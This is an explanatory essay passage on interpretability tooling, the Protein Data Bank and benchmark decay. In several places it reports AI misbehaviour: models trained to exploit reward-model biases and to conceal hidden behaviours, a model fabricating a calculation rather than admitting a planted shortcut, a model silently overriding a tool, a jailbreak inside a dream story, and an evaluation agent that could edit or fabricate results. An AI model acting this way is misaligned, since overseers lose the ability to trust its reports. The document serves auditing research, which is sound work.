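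## Interpretability's own tools: libraries, feature dictionaries and trained explainers

Interpretability researchers have been sharing tools for most of a decade, and some of those tools have gone out of use. The libraries that give access to a network's activations broke or fell behind because other software changed, and there is little sign that more capable AI has made any of them unnecessary. The objection to preparation applies better to methods of interpretation. In some tests since late 2025, language models trained to describe activations in words have beaten methods that people designed step by step. These models still depend on prepared questions and outside checks, and an agent given one as a tool doesn't always do better.

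### Libraries that give access to activations

Lucid, released in 2018, let researchers generate images showing what a neuron in a vision network responds to. Its developers built it on TensorFlow 1, Google's machine-learning framework at the time. TensorFlow 2 ran programs differently, and most interpretability researchers moved to a rival framework, PyTorch. Lucid's developers never ported it, but the technique survived in Lucent, a library in which another developer rewrote Lucid's main functions for PyTorch.

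The first two versions of TransformerLens, the library that Haklay and colleagues' agent used, contained their own implementation of the transformer, and contributors had to fit every new model into it. This meant that code for patching a head in GPT-2 Small also worked on other models. But Larson (2026), the library's maintainer, explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that each new architecture took a lot of work, and support fell behind the models that people wanted to study. Any difference between the library's version of a model and the one on Hugging Face, where most developers publish open models, could also cause bugs.

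Such differences matter more in newer designs. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. According to the TransformerLens documentation page *Special Cases*, a small numerical error in such a model can change which sub-network is used, which makes the error larger.

TransformerLens 3.0, released in April 2026, keeps the Hugging Face code and adds an adapter for each architecture. The adapter specifies where to find the attention heads and other components. The library supported about two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out and now supports 48 architectures.

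TransformerLens kept its basic commands when the implementation beneath them changed. One of them, run_with_cache, runs a model and records its activations. Another, run_with_hooks, lets a researcher change activations during the run, as in activation patching. The migration guide lists both as unchanged, so a researcher repeating the experiment with Mary and John could keep most of her code and change how it loads the model. She would have to be careful with the weights, because the old loader adjusted them to make them easier to analyse, and the new one leaves them alone unless she turns on a compatibility mode. The old loader still works, but the maintainers intend to remove it in the next major version.

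NNsight works with existing PyTorch models, so it never had to keep up with new architectures the way libraries that rebuild models do. NDIF, an associated service, runs large models on shared hardware for researchers who don't have enough of their own. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) acknowledges a grant from the US National Science Foundation and a researcher who rebuilt another library, pyvene, on top of NNsight. The software depends on PyTorch remaining in use, and the service also depends on continued funding.

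Lack of upkeep may be a bigger threat to these libraries than AI is. Larson took over TransformerLens in February 2026 because his predecessor had to step back, and the rewrite took more than a year. Much research relies on the software, but a funding request on Manifund, where donors support individual projects, included only $10,000 for the predecessor's work.

AI may soon do part of this upkeep. Larson is working on a tool that would have Claude draft an adapter for a new architecture, and he hopes to automate the whole job eventually. If he succeeds, the adapters people write by hand today will have saved future models very little work. But contributors also have to test each adapter by comparing its outputs with the original model's, and adapters written by Claude would need those tests just as much.

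### Neuron labels and sparse autoencoders

Once researchers can record activations, they have to decide which parts of the network to describe. The obvious choice is the individual neuron. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), a team at OpenAI automated the labelling in four steps:

1. Run the network on a large amount of text and collect the passages on which the neuron is most active.
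2. Have a language model read those passages and write a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give only the description to a model that acts as a simulator, and have it predict how active the neuron will be on each token of some new passages.
4. Score the description by how closely the predictions match the neuron's real activity.

Suppose a neuron is most active on "Mary", "John" and "Sarah", and the model labels it "first names". The simulator will predict high activity on "Tom" and low activity on "store". If the neuron also responds to the names of months, the simulator will wrongly predict low activity on those, and the score will fall.

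OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most scored poorly, partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata recently estimated that about 70% of neurons have one main meaning, which suggests that GPT-4's limits may also have contributed to the low scores.

The scoring method has lasted better than the labels. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) used a later version of the method, with a simulator trained for the purpose, to score concepts from a system that didn't exist in 2023.

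A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to avoid the problem of neurons with several meanings by using a different decomposition of the network. It learns a large dictionary of directions in the space of activations and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. In the version that Huang and colleagues used for comparison, the rebuilt activation is

a′ = W_dec · TopK(W_enc · (a − b))

where *a* is the original activation and *b* is a learned offset. The matrix W_enc gives every dictionary entry a score, TopK keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the others to zero, and W_dec turns what remains back into an activation. Training adjusts the matrices to make ‖a − a′‖², the squared difference between the original and the copy, as small as possible. An activation of 4,096 numbers might have a dictionary of 32,768 entries, of which only 50 can be active at once. Researchers then label each entry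 much as they would label a neuron.

SAEs only partly build in human knowledge. People decided that a concept should be a direction and that few concepts should be active at a time, but SAEs learn the concepts themselves through training. Sutton's argument therefore counts more against those two decisions than against the learned concepts.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, especially on kinds of prompts that were missing from the training data. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations using labelled examples. The team then made SAE research a lower priority. The probe was the older and simpler method, so this wasn't a case of more capable AI bypassing a prepared tool. The comparison also concerned a task for which people already had labels, whereas an SAE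 can reveal a concept that nobody had thought to look for.

Tests from 2026 are mixed on whether SAEs help with that kind of discovery. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave an SAE to an agent investigating a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave. The model exploited supposed biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, in the reward models that score responses during training. The SAE had an entry for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the model's odd habits, and it didn't reliably help the agent find the cause. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with an SAE whose training data included documents describing the biases, so that SAE may have worked partly as a way to search those documents.

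Still, researchers haven't abandoned SAEs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used SAE features to check the output of their newer method. In one test by Huang and colleagues, SAE entries matched a known concept directly more often than the newer system's entries did. Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring models' internals, is also adding SAEs. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the same post that introduced the site's collaboration with Anthropic on the newer method.

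### Training a model to explain activations

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that tools like SAEs "don't speak for themselves", because a trained researcher still has to interpret their results. One solution is to train a language model to do the interpreting. Huang and colleagues argue for this in much the same way as Sutton. They argue that hand-designed interpretability agents are limited by general-purpose models not trained for interpretability. Developers can instead train an explainer directly on predictions about a model's behaviour, because those predictions can be compared with what the model does.

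Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a copy of the model under study to answer questions about that model's activations. The question contains placeholder tokens, and the software adds a recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here *h* is the oracle's activation after its second layer and *v* is the recorded activation. Rescaling *v* to the length of *h* gives the two equal weight. The oracle then answers in ordinary language.

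The training set had about a million examples of three types. In some, the oracle answered questions about instructions the model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest it predicted the words just before or after the recorded activations. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

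One test used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that secretly followed encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier interpretability method 52%. The earlier methods were pipelines of one to four steps that people had tuned for each task. For the oracle, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions per task and kept the one that worked better on separate validation prompts. On four auditing tasks, the oracle matched or beat every other interpretability method tested. On three of them it matched or beat the best method of any kind, and on the fourth a method that only prompted the model did better.

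Training on more varied examples usually improved the results, as someone who accepts the bitter lesson would expect. Of 12 combinations of model and test, 10 did best with the full training set. After Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about invented people, the models could answer over 80% of open-ended questions about them. But oracles for the open models recovered only about 14% of the facts from activations. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the activations may not have encoded the facts very robustly.

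Huang and colleagues' predictive concept decoder adds a step that people can inspect. An encoder reduces each activation to 16 concepts from a learned dictionary, and a decoder answers questions using only those concepts. Most of the training needs no labelled answers. The model under study processes 32 tokens of web text, and the decoder predicts the next 16 tokens from the concepts found in the second half of that text. The team then trains the decoder on questions about what the model assumes about its user.

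The decoder sometimes gave information that was missing from the model's own answers. In one test, the team gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer to a maths question. When asked whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to make up a clever calculation, whereas the decoder tended to mention the shortcut. In another test, a jailbreak hid a harmful request in a story about a dream. The decoder named the harmful action in 50% of its answers, compared with less than 30% for every other method.

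The 16-concept limit lets people trace an answer back to a few concepts, but it can lower the decoder's score. Removing the limit more than tripled the score on one of the other jailbreaks, even though the decoder had never seen unreduced activations in training. This fits Sutton's view that structure people build in can hold a system back, but without the limit, a person has much less to check an answer against. More training data did little to make the concepts easier to interpret after about 100 million tokens, and ordinary SAEs with 50 active entries overtook them.

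Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder, or NLA, goes further by dispensing with questions. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short text. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for texts that lead to a small error

‖h − AR(z)‖²

where *h* is the activation, *z* is the text and AR is the reconstructor. The quality measure is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

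This objective doesn't require the text to make sense to a person, and some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The team therefore first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from a detailed prompt about what a language model might be "thinking about" as it read. So even this method starts from people's ideas of what an explanation should look like. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

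An NLA let the agent investigating the misbehaving Haiku find the cause without access to the model's training data. The team says no earlier tool had reliably allowed this. The NLA's own training data didn't include the documents about reward-model biases, but the NLA started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its weights already held some knowledge of them. When the agent could search just the early training data, which contained the documents, it did well by searching, and the NLA didn't improve its results.

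### What trained explainers still need

These explainers seem to illustrate the bitter lesson, since general training has replaced much of what people used to design for each task. They still need the activations, and therefore the access software described above. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could study Claude because they work at Anthropic, which doesn't give outsiders its models' activations. The explanations also depend on the choice of layer. When the team trained NLAs on a later layer of the misbehaving Haiku, the explanations mentioned individual biases but not the idea behind them.

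Explainers that answer questions also need good training questions. Karvonen and colleagues took their questions about hidden instructions from LatentQA, a 2024 dataset. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) suspected that these questions were often hard to answer from activations, and that training on them may have encouraged oracles to guess. They replaced the dataset with one written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet split a model's written reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part. Each question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the activations recorded on that text.

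Changing only the questions raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.310, on a scale where chance is zero. That was the largest single improvement in the study, and several changes together raised the score to 0.435. The team designed the benchmark around the same faults it was trying to fix, so the gains may be smaller on other tests. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about stored data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues were still using LatentQA in 2026, but more than a year of use doesn't show that anyone has verified a dataset.

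The greatest need is for independent checks, because all these explainers produce false claims. NLA explanations of a text about Korean historical records, for example, mentioned a particular source that wasn't in the text. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. Bauer and colleagues tried a similar test of agreement on the secret-word task. A single answer from the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times and kept only answers on which at least eight agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases had such an answer. Agreement is easy to measure, but an oracle can also give the same wrong answer all ten times.

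Other methods can provide stronger evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and the NLA's texts suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. Anthropic then found training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. In another case, a calculation tool gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. The team confirmed this by tracing the influence of SAE features on the answer.

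Researchers can also edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes, much as they do with activation patching. In one test, Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, and according to the NLA's explanation it planned to end with "rabbit". The team changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation. The edit changed the rhyme as intended only about half the time, so the explanation had captured something that influenced the model but probably not the whole plan.

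Simpler methods may sometimes be enough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all the tests they used to track the NLA's training. Bauer and colleagues say that people can often learn as much by reading a model's written reasoning. NLAs also take a lot of compute. Most of the training for an NLA on Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, and the NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation it explains.

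### When an agent has to use the tools

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools help an agent find hidden behaviours. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, which could always chat with the target model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The team ran every combination of target and tool 16 times.

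| What the agent had | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| One of three ways to prompt the model outside normal chat | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same three, with another model writing many prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The agent could have the target continue a raw text, write the user's next message, or begin its answer with words the agent chose. These three ways of prompting helped only when a second model generated the prompts. Without that model, in two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. When the agent could choose the first words of an answer, it often picked words the target would probably have said anyway.

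Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, because a tool can produce useful evidence without helping the agent using it. Some tools distracted the agent. For example, under honesty steering, targets often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. At other times the agent had the right evidence but missed its meaning. One target cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. An SAE surfaced features about input and output formats in competitive programming, but agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

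Interpretability tools helped mainly on the easier targets. The team had taught some models their behaviour by training them on documents describing it, and had used a milder form of training against confession. On these models, the tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For one of the behaviours, scepticism towards AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. With stronger training against confession, the same group of tools made the agent slightly worse on average. One would not have expected this from Karvonen and colleagues' results on individual tasks.

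The second model, which writes prompts, makes up for a weakness in the agent, so it fits premise 1 of the objection. A stronger investigator could probably write varied prompts itself, and Sheshadri and colleagues accept that how a tool is packaged may matter less as agents improve. But they tested only Haiku 4.5 as the investigator. The audit of the misbehaving Haiku used a stronger investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the SAE still didn't reliably help, which suggests that a better agent isn't enough to make every tool useful.

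The team has released the 56 models, so others can repeat the comparison with a newer investigator. The team planted the hidden behaviours and so knows what an investigator should find, although the base model may have had other faults that nobody recorded. Newer investigators may also have been trained on descriptions of the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 for their audit because it had no knowledge of the paper that introduced the misbehaving model.

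### Checking an agent's claims against its code

Even an agent that uses its tools well may report something that its experiments don't support. MechEvalAgent, a system from Chenhao Tan's group described in *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), evaluates interpretability research by running its code as well as reading the report. It receives the original prompts, plan, code, data and final write-up, and separate agents judge different aspects of the work. The system runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and uses Scribe, Goodfire's software for giving agents a live notebook, which keeps a record of every run and error.

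Early versions of MechEvalAgent risked changing the files they were supposed to evaluate, so the developers restricted the agent's access and used version control to detect any edits. They also added a second agent to verify the results of each replication, in case the first had made them up. A more reliable model might not need the second agent, but the access restrictions take little effort to keep and would let a person confirm that the evidence is unaltered without having to trust the model.

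Rerunning the code can show that a reported number didn't come from it, but can't by itself show that the experiment was a good test of the claim. If an agent says that a head passes forward the name that occurs once, but has tested it only on sentences about Mary and John, rerunning the code will give the same reassuring result. Someone also has to test the head on different text, as Haklay and colleagues did with the head in Pythia-160M.

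## The Protein Data Bank: records that outlasted the methods built on them

Lucid, one of the older interpretability libraries, dates only from 2018, so it's too early to tell from interpretability's own history whether any kind of preparation lasts for decades. Structural biology has a much longer record. The Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of the measured structures of proteins and other large biological molecules, opened in 1971. Since then, researchers have replaced the leading methods for predicting protein structure several times, and most of those methods drew on the archive. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which largely solved the problem for single proteins in 2020, was trained on it too. The PDB is the strongest precedent for the claim that verified data outlast any particular model. It applies less well to interpretability, because proteins stay the same while AI companies replace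 their models every few months.

### What the archive stores

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which strongly affects how it works. Reading the order of the amino acids is inexpensive, but *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. An entry in the Protein Data Bank (PDB) gives the coordinates of the atoms and describes the molecule and the experiment. In 2025, 53.1% of new deposits came from X-ray crystallography, which infers the positions of atoms from how a crystal scatters X-rays, and 45.3% came from electron microscopy. These figures are from *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*, a report by RCSB PDB, the archive's US partner.

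*The data universe of structural biology* (Berman, Vallat and Lawson, 2020) traces the archive to informal meetings in the 1960s, when sharing a structure meant mailing punched cards or magnetic tape. Some of those involved already hoped that a collection of structures would help predict new ones. In June 1971, the crystallographer Walter Hamilton offered to host the collection at Brookhaven National Laboratory. It opened that autumn with seven structures.

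Contributing structures was voluntary at first, and Hamilton's successor wrote to crystallographers to encourage it. In the 1980s, researchers campaigned for journals to make sharing a condition of publication. The International Union of Crystallography issued guidelines in 1989, and virtually all relevant journals eventually required authors to deposit their structures. RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics* lists 507 entries in 1990, 13,583 in 2000, 69,486 in 2010 and 172,815 in 2020. The total passed 250,000 in March 2026.

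The checks also took decades to develop. A crystal structure is partly an interpretation, because the researcher fits a model of the atoms to the measurements. The archive's staff originally checked little more than formatting and obvious errors, then added tests of geometry and chemistry. The archive did not require crystallographers to deposit the underlying measurements until 2008. This change, together with suspicions that some entries were fraudulent, led the archive to bring in outside experts, who tried out possible checks on all 70,000 or so existing structures. Each new entry now gets a report on how well the model fits the measurements and how it compares with the rest of the archive. The PDB was useful long before its data were verified to today's standard.

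Its software and formats have changed far more than its records. The original file format had 80 columns because punched cards did, and very large structures had to be split across several files. Berman and colleagues report that a more flexible replacement, mmCIF, met strong resistance because hundreds of programs used the old format. Developers of crystallography software agreed to adopt mmCIF only in 2011, and the archive made it compulsory for new crystal structures in 2019. Feng, Balasubramaniyan and colleagues (2026) report in *Protein Data Bank (PDB) Archive* that the archive will stop issuing four-character identifiers in July 2027 because it is running out of them. Existing entries keep their old identifiers and gain longer ones, so entry 1ABC also becomes pdb_00001abc. If someone corrects an entry's coordinates, the archive keeps the earlier version as well.

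### A blind test every two years

Researchers who test a prediction method on structures already in the archive may have used those structures to develop it. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has avoided this problem since 1994. Every two years, experimenters give the organisers structures that are not yet public. The organisers release only the amino acid sequences, and research groups submit predictions. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results. Assessors cannot compete in the parts they judge (CASP, 2026), and *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking* reports that they don't know who made each prediction.

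One common score is the global distance test, or GDT. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula as

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where Pₙ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within *n* ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre.) If 40% are within 1 Å, 60% within 2 Å, 80% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is 70. The formula takes no account of how a group made its prediction, so the same test could compare methods that had almost nothing in common.

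CASP's first sixteen rounds used about 1,300 targets. Each round uses new targets, so a model that has memorised old answers gains little. Fixed sets of checked problems lack this protection, and two prominent ones, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, lost much of their value within about two years. CASP's organisers also make the test harder as methods improve. Their rule of thumb for 2026 was that a protein is probably too easy if AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold 2, can model it well. They expect to publish the 2026 results at the end of November.

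### Methods that came and went

Template modelling starts from the known structure of a related protein. Proteins with similar sequences usually have similar shapes, so a researcher can find the closest match in the PDB, copy its structure and adjust the parts that differ. A related method, threading, fits a sequence onto many known shapes to see which suits it best. Both methods need a suitable structure in the PDB. *Improving protein tertiary structure prediction by deep learning and distance prediction* reports that even in the 2020 round of CASP, 38 of 92 protein domains (parts that fold more or less independently) had no template or none that researchers could recognise.

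Fragment assembly can predict a protein's structure without a known structure from a close relative. Rosetta, a program that David Baker's group developed in the 1990s, takes short pieces from many known structures and searches for a combination with low energy. In the sixth round of CASP, it predicted the structure of one small protein to within 1.5 Å without a template. Other researchers tried to simulate the physical forces directly. That approach depended much less on the archive but took too much computation for even moderately large proteins.

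A later approach used evidence from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other. Researchers can look for such pairs by aligning the sequences of many related proteins, which places corresponding amino acids in the same column. The first AlphaFold gave statistics from these alignments to a neural network. On the 2018 targets without templates, its total score was 52.8, compared with 36.6 for the next group, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. DeepMind then replaced that system with a completely different one for the 2020 round.

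### What AlphaFold 2 learned and what people built in

Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 on PDB structures released by the end of April 2018, when the archive had roughly 140,000 entries. They first trained a network on these structures and used it to predict the structures of about 356,000 other sequences. They then trained a new network from scratch, taking a quarter of the examples from the PDB and the rest from the more confident predictions. Most of the final training examples were therefore predictions from a network that had learned from measured structures. The team says that PDB data alone were enough for high accuracy and that adding the predictions improved it considerably.

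At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.

This was not a simple victory for general methods over human knowledge. AlphaFold 2 did drop many hand-made features. It learned to place hydrogen bonds, for instance, without a formula for scoring them. But people had built a good deal of biology and geometry into the network:

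- It receives an alignment of related sequences, and templates from the PDB where they exist.
- It keeps a record for every pair of amino acids and updates these records in groups of three. This reflects the triangle inequality, d(i, j) ≤ d(i, k) + d(k, j), which the distances between any three points in space must satisfy.
- It treats each amino acid as a rigid body that can move and turn, and its calculations give the same structure however the whole protein is rotated.

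Jumper and colleagues say this design lets the network learn "far more efficiently from the limited data in the PDB". Their ablations suggest that several parts of the design contributed to accuracy. Training took about 11 days on 128 processor cores, so massive computation alone can't explain the result.

Accuracy fell substantially when the alignment had fewer than about 30 related sequences, while going beyond 100 brought little gain. The team also tried removing two large databases of sequences, many from environmental samples. Removing one lowered the average GDT by 0.4 points, removing the other lowered it by 0.7, and removing both lowered it by 6.1. If the team had removed only one at a time, as Rajasekaran did with the parts of his harness, both databases would have looked almost unnecessary.

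Some parts did turn out to matter little for accuracy. A final adjustment using a physical model of the forces between atoms corrected small violations of chemical rules but didn't make the predictions more accurate. After CASP14, the team also found that it could stop averaging over repeated runs with different samples of the alignment, which made the network eight times faster with almost no change in accuracy.

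### What later systems removed

AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published in 2024, removed more of the built-in structure. It used much less of its computation on the alignment and replaced the rigid bodies with a diffusion model, which starts from random atom positions and gradually corrects them. It kept the alignment and the updates in groups of three, and it still learned from the PDB.

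Meta's ESMFold dropped the alignment and instead used a protein language model, which learns patterns in sequences by filling in missing amino acids. This made it faster than AlphaFold 2 but generally less accurate. It still needed known structures to learn how to turn those patterns into a shape.

The results of CASP16, held in 2024, suggest that sequence alignments are not obsolete. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaFold 3 was only modestly better than AlphaFold 2. On single proteins, the best individual entry did slightly better than AlphaFold 3, and its developers had put much of their effort into building good alignments. There was little room for further improvement, because the best predictions already matched the experimental structures to about within experimental uncertainty.

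In CASP16, deep learning did no better than older methods at predicting RNA structures, and both did badly without a template. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is probably that the PDB contains few RNA structures. Only 116 of the more than 15,000 entries it released in 2024 were RNA-only. RNA may also be harder to predict than proteins, so the shortage of records may not explain the whole difference. But the result is what one would expect if AlphaFold's success with proteins depended heavily on the archive.

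### Why the records lasted

A PDB entry gives the positions of atoms in a molecule, which don't change when someone invents a better predictor. Researchers can also use the entry however they like. Template modelling copied whole structures, Rosetta cut them into fragments and AlphaFold 2 trained on them, and none of these methods required a change in what the archive recorded. The founders hoped the archive would help with prediction, but if they had built a workflow for 1970s predictors instead, it would have been much less useful.

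Outside checks gave people a reason to trust the results of experiments they hadn't done. Each record had also taken so much work that nobody could easily remake the collection when a new method came along. This is the biggest difference between the PDB and scaffolding that a strong agent could rewrite in an hour. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Baker and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind. Liang and Zardecki (2025), in *RCSB Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, say that the prize-winning work "depended critically" on open access to these structures. They work for the archive, but AlphaFold 2 was trained on its structures, which supports their claim.

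New methods have made the archive more valuable instead of replacing it. Experimenters use AlphaFold's predictions to help interpret their own measurements, and at CASP16, predictions helped an assessor suggest improvements to three experimental structures. The archive released 15,730 structures in 2025, up from 14,006 in 2020.

The predictions are less likely to last. AlphaFold's public database holds more than 214 million structures, but a better model could produce a new set without new experiments. The PDB's US website offers some of these predictions alongside the measured structures and labels them separately, which helps stop people from treating a prediction as evidence.

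All of this required upkeep. A consortium took over the archive from Brookhaven in 1999, and an international partnership has run it since 2003. The PDB is also unusually successful, so it shows that shared records can last half a century but not how often they do.

### Proteins stay the same, but networks are replaced

An interpretability record can be as accurate as a PDB entry, and networks are in one respect easier to preserve than proteins, since anyone can copy an open model exactly. But haemoglobin will still matter to medicine in 50 years, and by then few people may care about GPT-2 Small.

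Old protein records also help with new proteins, because evolution reuses shapes. Language models share some features too, since most are transformers trained on similar text, but a researcher can't assume that a particular head or SAE entry has a counterpart in the next model. Trained explainers don't yet solve this problem. Karvonen and colleagues made each activation oracle from a copy of the model it was supposed to explain, so a new model needs a new oracle. An explainer trained on many networks that also worked on networks outside its training data would be closer to AlphaFold. If researchers could build one, records from old networks would become much more valuable, as PDB records did.

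Until then, the records most likely to last are those for which the age of the network doesn't matter. These include open models that researchers keep as fixed objects of study. If many groups test their methods on the same version of Pythia-160M, they can compare a method from 2030 with one from 2026, even if nobody uses the model for anything else. Networks with a known mechanism or a planted behaviour, such as the 56 that Sheshadri and colleagues released, are useful for the same reason. They would need occasional replacement, because later investigators may have read about the answers. Researchers could follow CASP by training new networks for each round and keeping what they planted secret until all the entries were in. This would be easier than finding unpublished proteins, though a method that finds planted behaviours might miss ones that arise naturally.

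Most other records would become outdated quickly. An SAE describes one layer of one network, so its dictionary loses most of its use when researchers move on to other networks. Recorded activations are bulky, and anyone who has the weights can produce them again. Labels written by a language model resemble AlphaFold's predictions more than PDB entries, since a better model can write better labels. OpenAI's 2023 descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 XL are probably less useful today than the neurons' activity on particular texts, which researchers can still use to check a new description.

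Closed models are a more difficult case. Once a company retires a model and stops running it, outsiders can't repeat experiments on it, so the surviving records become irreplaceable. Outsiders also can't check those records, which would make them more like a crystal structure published before 2008 without the measurements behind it. A company could avoid this by preserving the weights and letting independent researchers run experiments on them, even if it never released the weights to the public.

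## SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath: checked problems that soon lost their value

The Protein Data Bank's records have stayed useful for half a century, but two sets of verified problems for testing AI models lost most of their value much sooner. OpenAI helped build SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, in August 2024 and stopped using it 18 months later. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, in July 2025. By September 2026, one model could solve nearly all of that part. Both cases are evidence against the claim that verified data outlast any particular model, although more capable models were only part of the reason the problems lost their value.

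### How people checked SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a bug report or request that the project's developers have since dealt with. The agent gets the report and the code from before the developers' fix, and has to edit the code. Its edit must then pass two groups of tests that the agent can't see. The first group failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, so it should show whether the agent has solved the problem. The second group passed before and after the fix, and catches edits that break something else.

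The developers had written these tests to check their own fix, and some were unfair to anyone who fixed the problem differently. One report was about a library ignoring a certain setting. To pass, the agent's code had to issue a warning in the exact words the developers had chosen in a discussion the agent couldn't read.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened 1,699 of the tasks for such faults. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was and how likely its tests were to reject a valid solution. A single rating of 2 or 3 was enough to discard a task. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 from the rest. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these in the best harness OpenAI tried, about twice its score on the original set.

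The checking was fairly thorough, with about 5,100 task reviews in all. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks, because every task came from public code.

### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the test, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

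In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that the description didn't. One test imported a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't cover. One description covered a single bug, while its tests covered three.

The 59.4% covers only the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because a model often failed them. Unfair tests cause such failures, so the rate can't be applied to the whole set. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500. The full share could be higher, because the audit left out the other 362 problems, which would include most of the tests that are too lenient. If the 82 problems were impossible, a model that had never seen the answers could score at most about 84%. Scores that levelled off near 81% were therefore poor evidence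 that the models had stopped improving.

Some models had apparently been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these required a parameter called edit_only, which the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had information about the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID. GPT-5 had access to the answers, but another model checked that its prompts didn't reveal too much. The test is good evidence that some answers had leaked, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much the leaks raised any model's score.

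### The replacement lasted five months

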